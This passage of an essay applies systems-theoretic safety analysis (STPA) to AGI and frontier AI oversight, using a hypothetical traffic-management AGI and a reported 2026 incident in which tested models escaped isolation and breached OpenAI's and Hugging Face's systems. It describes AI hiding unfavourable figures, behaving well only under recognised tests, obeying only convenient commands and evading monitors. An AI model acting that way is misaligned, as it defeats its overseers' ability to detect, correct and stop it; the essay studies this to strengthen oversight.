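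Vague requirements are easier to fix. McLean and colleagues note that police crash reports often serve legal purposes more than crash prevention, so an AGI trained on them could learn little about why crashes happen, even from every report. Instead of asking for "high-quality" data, an analyst could require the state road authority to compare MILTON's crash records with hospital admissions each month and publish the number of injuries missing from MILTON's records.

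Another benefit of that check is that its evidence comes from outside MILTON. McLean and colleagues consider it critical that human controllers can access the AGI's "mind", meaning its data, simulations and plans. They also warn that MILTON might hide crash or emissions figures that reflect badly on it, to avoid losing functions or autonomy. If MILTON produces the display of its own mind, it could hide the figures there too.

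The five-minute rule has a similar weakness. It can stop commands that do not belong to the plan on the screen, but it cannot detect a plan with a misleading description. The management team needs evidence from sources outside MILTON's control. Ambulance crews' own records of their journey times would be better than road cameras, because MILTON runs the surveillance systems.

A control structure can make this dependence hard to see. It might show the regulator receiving incident reports from the management team and error logs from the developer. These look independent even if both come from MILTON's records. The analyst has to trace each feedback arrow back to the person or instrument that made the original observation.

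## How the approach compares with other work on AI safety

The companies that build the most capable AI models train them to behave well, test what the models can do and, more recently, try to write down why they believe a training run is safe. They rarely start from the kind of diagram STPA uses, which shows who controls whom. Their methods overlap with STPA but differ from it in what they are meant to make safe.

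### The model, the decision, the argument and the controllers

In alignment training, the developer adjusts the model itself until it pursues the goals people intended. If this worked perfectly, MILTON would give ambulances enough weight to keep the road to the hospital open, and nobody would need to stop it.

Developers use capability evaluations to test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, and set rules for what they will do depending on the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Other developers have similar rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common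 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting development among their shared features.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

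STPA analyses the whole set of controllers, including people who never work directly with the model. The differences between the four approaches are easier to see when all of them are applied to the same problem.

| Approach | What it works on | A question it would ask about MILTON |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model | Does MILTON give ambulances the weight that people intended? |
| Capability evaluation | The decision to develop or release | Can MILTON mislead its management team, and should the state adopt it if it can? |
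| Safety case | The argument for that decision | What evidence supports the claim that ambulances will reach the hospital? |
| STPA | The controllers | Who can stop a plan that closes the road, and would they know in time? |

The laboratories' safeguards already extend beyond the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments. When its own staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

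An STPA analyst would ask what happens before the 35 seconds begin, when somebody has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious and give the order. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* cites OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents, in which review took about 30 minutes. With a delay like that, a faster off switch would make little difference. The automatic stop removes the human delay, but only for events that the monitor can detect.

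The Preparedness Framework also contains a small control structure. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All three are part of the company that wants to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On the same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The new rules may well be stricter, but an analyst would still record that the company can change the limit it is supposed to observe, and would ask who outside the company could object.

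### Ten human factors researchers on AGI

Researchers in human factors, Salmon's discipline, disagree about whether alignment can work and even about whether AGI is possible. In 2023, Salmon and nine others in the field jointly published their separate answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which ideas from human factors matter most for it, and how the discipline can help make it safe.

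Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham argued that alignment cannot solve the problem. In Baber's view, alignment treats human values as quantities that a machine can maximise, but people's values are not clear or consistent enough for that. If designers correct the machine's list of values, the machine may respond with a new list of its own, leading to an arms race. Letting the machine infer values by watching people relies on the same assumption. Baber would rather have an AGI learn from the experienced consequences of actions, case by case and through negotiation. The objection is strongest against attempts to write human values down as a formula. Many AI researchers would call Baber's alternative alignment too, because it also tries to change how the machine makes choices.

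Salmon's greatest concern was still the one in the 2019 article: an AGI that causes a catastrophe when it "simply seeks to do what it was designed to do". An alignment researcher could reply that such a machine had the wrong goal and was never aligned. But the people who specified the goal may find that out only when the machine meets a situation they had not considered, as happened with the anti-theft device on the ferry. Tony Carden of WorkSafe Victoria took a position between Baber's and the laboratories'. Carden considered alignment research and legal limits on the owners of AI essential but insufficient.

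Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University did not think AGI was possible, because humans and machines are intelligent in different ways, and recommended building narrow AI for dull, dirty or dangerous jobs. The general-purpose models of 2026 make it much harder to argue that AGI is impossible than it was in 2023. Cooke also thought that if AGI did arrive, its risks would be no different from those of guns, planes and social media. The comparison with planes partly supports Salmon's programme, since engineers made planes safe with methods like the ones Salmon wants to use, but it overlooks that an AGI, unlike a plane, could mislead the people who inspect it.

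The joint summary reports a "clear consensus" that AGI could seriously threaten human health and wellbeing, which fits poorly with Cooke's answer. The ten were also far from a random sample of the discipline, since three worked at UniSC, and Baber, Carden, Peter Hancock and Neville Stanton had already written about AGI with members of that group.

Salmon listed STAMP, and STPA, which is based on it, among the methods that can forecast risks in complex systems. In the answers, Scott McLean, a member of Salmon's team who led the MILTON study, doubted that methods based on a hierarchy, such as STAMP, would suit future technologies, which will probably behave more like networks. McLean added that most human factors methods produce a static picture and take a long time to apply, while an AGI would learn and improve quickly.

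By February 2025, Salmon was applying the same argument to existing AI. He argued that current systems had already engaged in deceit, collusion and hacking, and that whether this counted as intelligence made no difference to the people harmed. He described regulation as crucial but only one part of a network of controls that also includes standards, training, codes of practice and incident reporting. He also highlighted interactions between AI agents, which he considered increasingly important but little studied.

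### What other researchers have done with STPA

*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, the earliest of three assessments from outside the group, reviewed ten techniques in 2023 and gave STPA the weakest of its three grades of recommendation. It judged STPA probably more useful for controlling AI systems than for aligning them. Because STPA takes so long to learn and apply, the review advised companies to start with bow tie analysis and save STPA for complex problems. Bow tie analysis is a simpler method that diagrams an unwanted event's causes, its consequences and the controls on each side.

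The review also described STPA's superiority as contested, because the method may find different causes of accidents rather than additional ones. This conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older techniques find and more. If the review is right, a company that replaced its older methods with STPA would miss some causes those methods find. The review's complaint that no standard procedure existed is out of date, because SAE International, an engineering standards body, published one in March 2025.

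Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to sort the ways people could lose control of an AI. They chose the simplest arrangement they could, in which a person controls a process that contains an AI already in operation. For each part of the control loop, they asked which features of an AI could make that part fail.

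| Part of the loop | One way to lose control |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision rules | People see that they should switch the AI off, but depend on it too much to do so |
| The controller's process model | People think that tests have confirmed the AI's goals, but the AI behaved well only because it recognised the tests |
| The controlled process | The AI obeys only the commands that suit its own goals |
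| The channels for commands and feedback | The AI claims that the person giving the command is an impostor |

Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment, but misaligned goals appear throughout their list as causes of lost control. An organisation can therefore use STPA to find where it is relying on a model having good goals, but it needs other methods to find out what the model's goals are.

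In one of their scenarios, an AGI refuses a command because it understands the system's objectives better than the controller does and sees that the command would create a hazard. A rule that the AGI must carry out every command would remove this useful safeguard, but a rule that allowed exceptions would give a misaligned AGI an excuse to refuse.

Barrett and colleagues tried out the framework on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to scan chats for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to use, and many rows of their general table fitted the case. This is weak evidence for the framework, because they tested their own work on a case they had invented and did not compare it with another method.

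*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches*, from June 2026, is closer to current practice. It examines a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software. The study defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Its control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. Together they have seven control actions, and the study lists 22 unsafe control actions for these. A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 types.

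In one example, the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger promptly but had to wait for the company's approval procedure, or the alert may have sat in a queue. Testing only the model would not reveal either cause.

The study also suggests a way to reduce the number of unsafe actions that an analyst misses. One of the agent's control actions is to run commands on a computer, and the matching unsafe action is to run commands beyond the scope of its task. This covers a vast range of behaviour without anyone having to predict it in detail. However, the resulting requirement is vague, because "stay within the task" gives an engineer little to test.

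Two companion methods found other kinds of problems. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, treats a company's published policies as an early design for a control structure. It found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including pausing or restricting a model. One named officer could approve the temporary use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named nobody with the matching power to reduce a model's use. The companies may have such people without saying so publicly.

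The second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is a way to find harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people work. For example, a human reviewer may read the agent's explanation of its code first, then check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Or a company may install a new model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.

The study used only public documents, so it could not confirm that any of these problems occurs in a real company, and the problems are deliberately unranked. It also covered only the company itself. Barrett and colleagues likewise left out the regulatory layers, and they left out interactions between several AI agents. Neither study therefore tests STPA on the parts of the problem that Salmon's 2025 article emphasised.

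### Supervising a more capable system

STPA depends heavily on whether each controller has an accurate process model. People supervising an AGI may be unable to form one, because the AGI can reason in ways they cannot follow and can predict their reactions better than they can predict its reactions.

Barrett and colleagues reply that people already control things more capable than themselves. A chief executive cannot know everything that thousands of employees know, yet analysts have applied STPA to such organisations. They concede that an AI may differ from a company in its speed, how hard it optimises and the scale at which it can deceive. The comparison is also weak because employees have separate interests and often report one another's misconduct, while many copies of one AI might all pursue the same goal.

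People can often control a system without fully understanding it. A bank can require two signatures for a large payment without knowing why either clerk wants to make it. The five-minute rule for MILTON's plans works the same way. A more capable AGI will be better at getting round such limits, so designing them is partly a problem for security engineers, who have to assume that an opponent is looking for gaps.

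Barrett and colleagues also consider the possibility that nobody could control such a system. They argue that even then, trying to draw the control structure could help its designers see that they should not build it. This would be useful, but only if someone had the power to cancel the project. Their framework does not address whether anyone should train or deploy a more capable system, and they leave open whether it can be applied to AGI. Thresholds such as OpenAI's are intended to settle whether to train or deploy a system, so STPA would complement them.

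### Regulators that move too slowly

A control structure that relies on a regulator may fail because AI changes faster than the regulator can act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged in October that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems. The institute hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, which will take time to develop. It does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

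Hancock made the objection more bluntly in the 2023 article, arguing that professional standards arrive too slowly to influence AGI and that companies readily drop human-centred design when it threatens their profits. Barrett and colleagues add that a few years without an accident may persuade a government to relax an existing rule, even if the country was merely lucky.

STPA offers a partial answer, because it treats delay as a hazard that designers can address. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* lists one such hazard, an AI that works too fast for its overseers to detect and stop a problem. Its proposed constraint is to slow the AI down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. The same logic could apply to regulation. If a regulator needs six weeks to review an update to MILTON, the law could require the developer to keep running the old version until the review is finished.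 The regulator could also set conditions in advance and leave urgent decisions to the management team.

Slowing the machine costs money, and a developer with fast competitors will resist it. Developers do accept some costs, such as the computing overhead of about 20 per cent that Constantin reported for OpenAI's new monitoring. However, a company that adopts a measure voluntarily can also drop it, so the analyst would want someone outside the company to be responsible for the requirement.

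The analysis can also become outdated when a company replaces its model, because the list of unsafe control actions may still describe the old system. The diagram of controllers will usually change less than the model does, so analysts could keep it and recheck only the entries in the list that the new model affects. Someone must be responsible for doing this before the new model goes into use, and must have the power to delay its release.

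### When a test reached real systems

An incident in 2026 shows what a system-level analysis could add. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full ability to attack computer systems. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

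The following reading illustrates STPA's questions and is not OpenAI's own analysis. An alignment researcher would ask why the models crossed a boundary in pursuit of their task, and an evaluator would learn that the models were good at breaking into systems. An STPA analyst would look first at the decision to reduce the safeguards. That was a reasonable control action for a test of full ability, but it became unsafe because the isolation had a way out. The people who made the decision evidently believed that the isolation would hold, so their process model was wrong.

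This leads to a requirement that connects the two controls. Nobody may reduce a model's safeguards until a separate team has tried and failed to break out of the test environment. The company's head of research security could be responsible for this requirement. To check the team's work, the company could secretly leave a way out and see whether the team finds it. If the model is better at breaking out than any available team, the team's failure is little evidence that the environment will contain the model, and the company would have to disconnect the environment physically.

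The analyst would also put Hugging Face on the diagram. It suffered a loss from a test it did not control, so it would need a quick way to report an intrusion to someone at OpenAI who could stop the test. An analysis limited to the model, or to OpenAI's decision to release it, could easily leave Hugging Face out.

All this is much easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI drew some similar lessons without STPA. Its proposals cover alignment, monitoring, security and incident response, and it wants governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. A fairer trial of STPA would give analysts the plans for a test before the test ran, then compare the dangers they found with those the company had listed.
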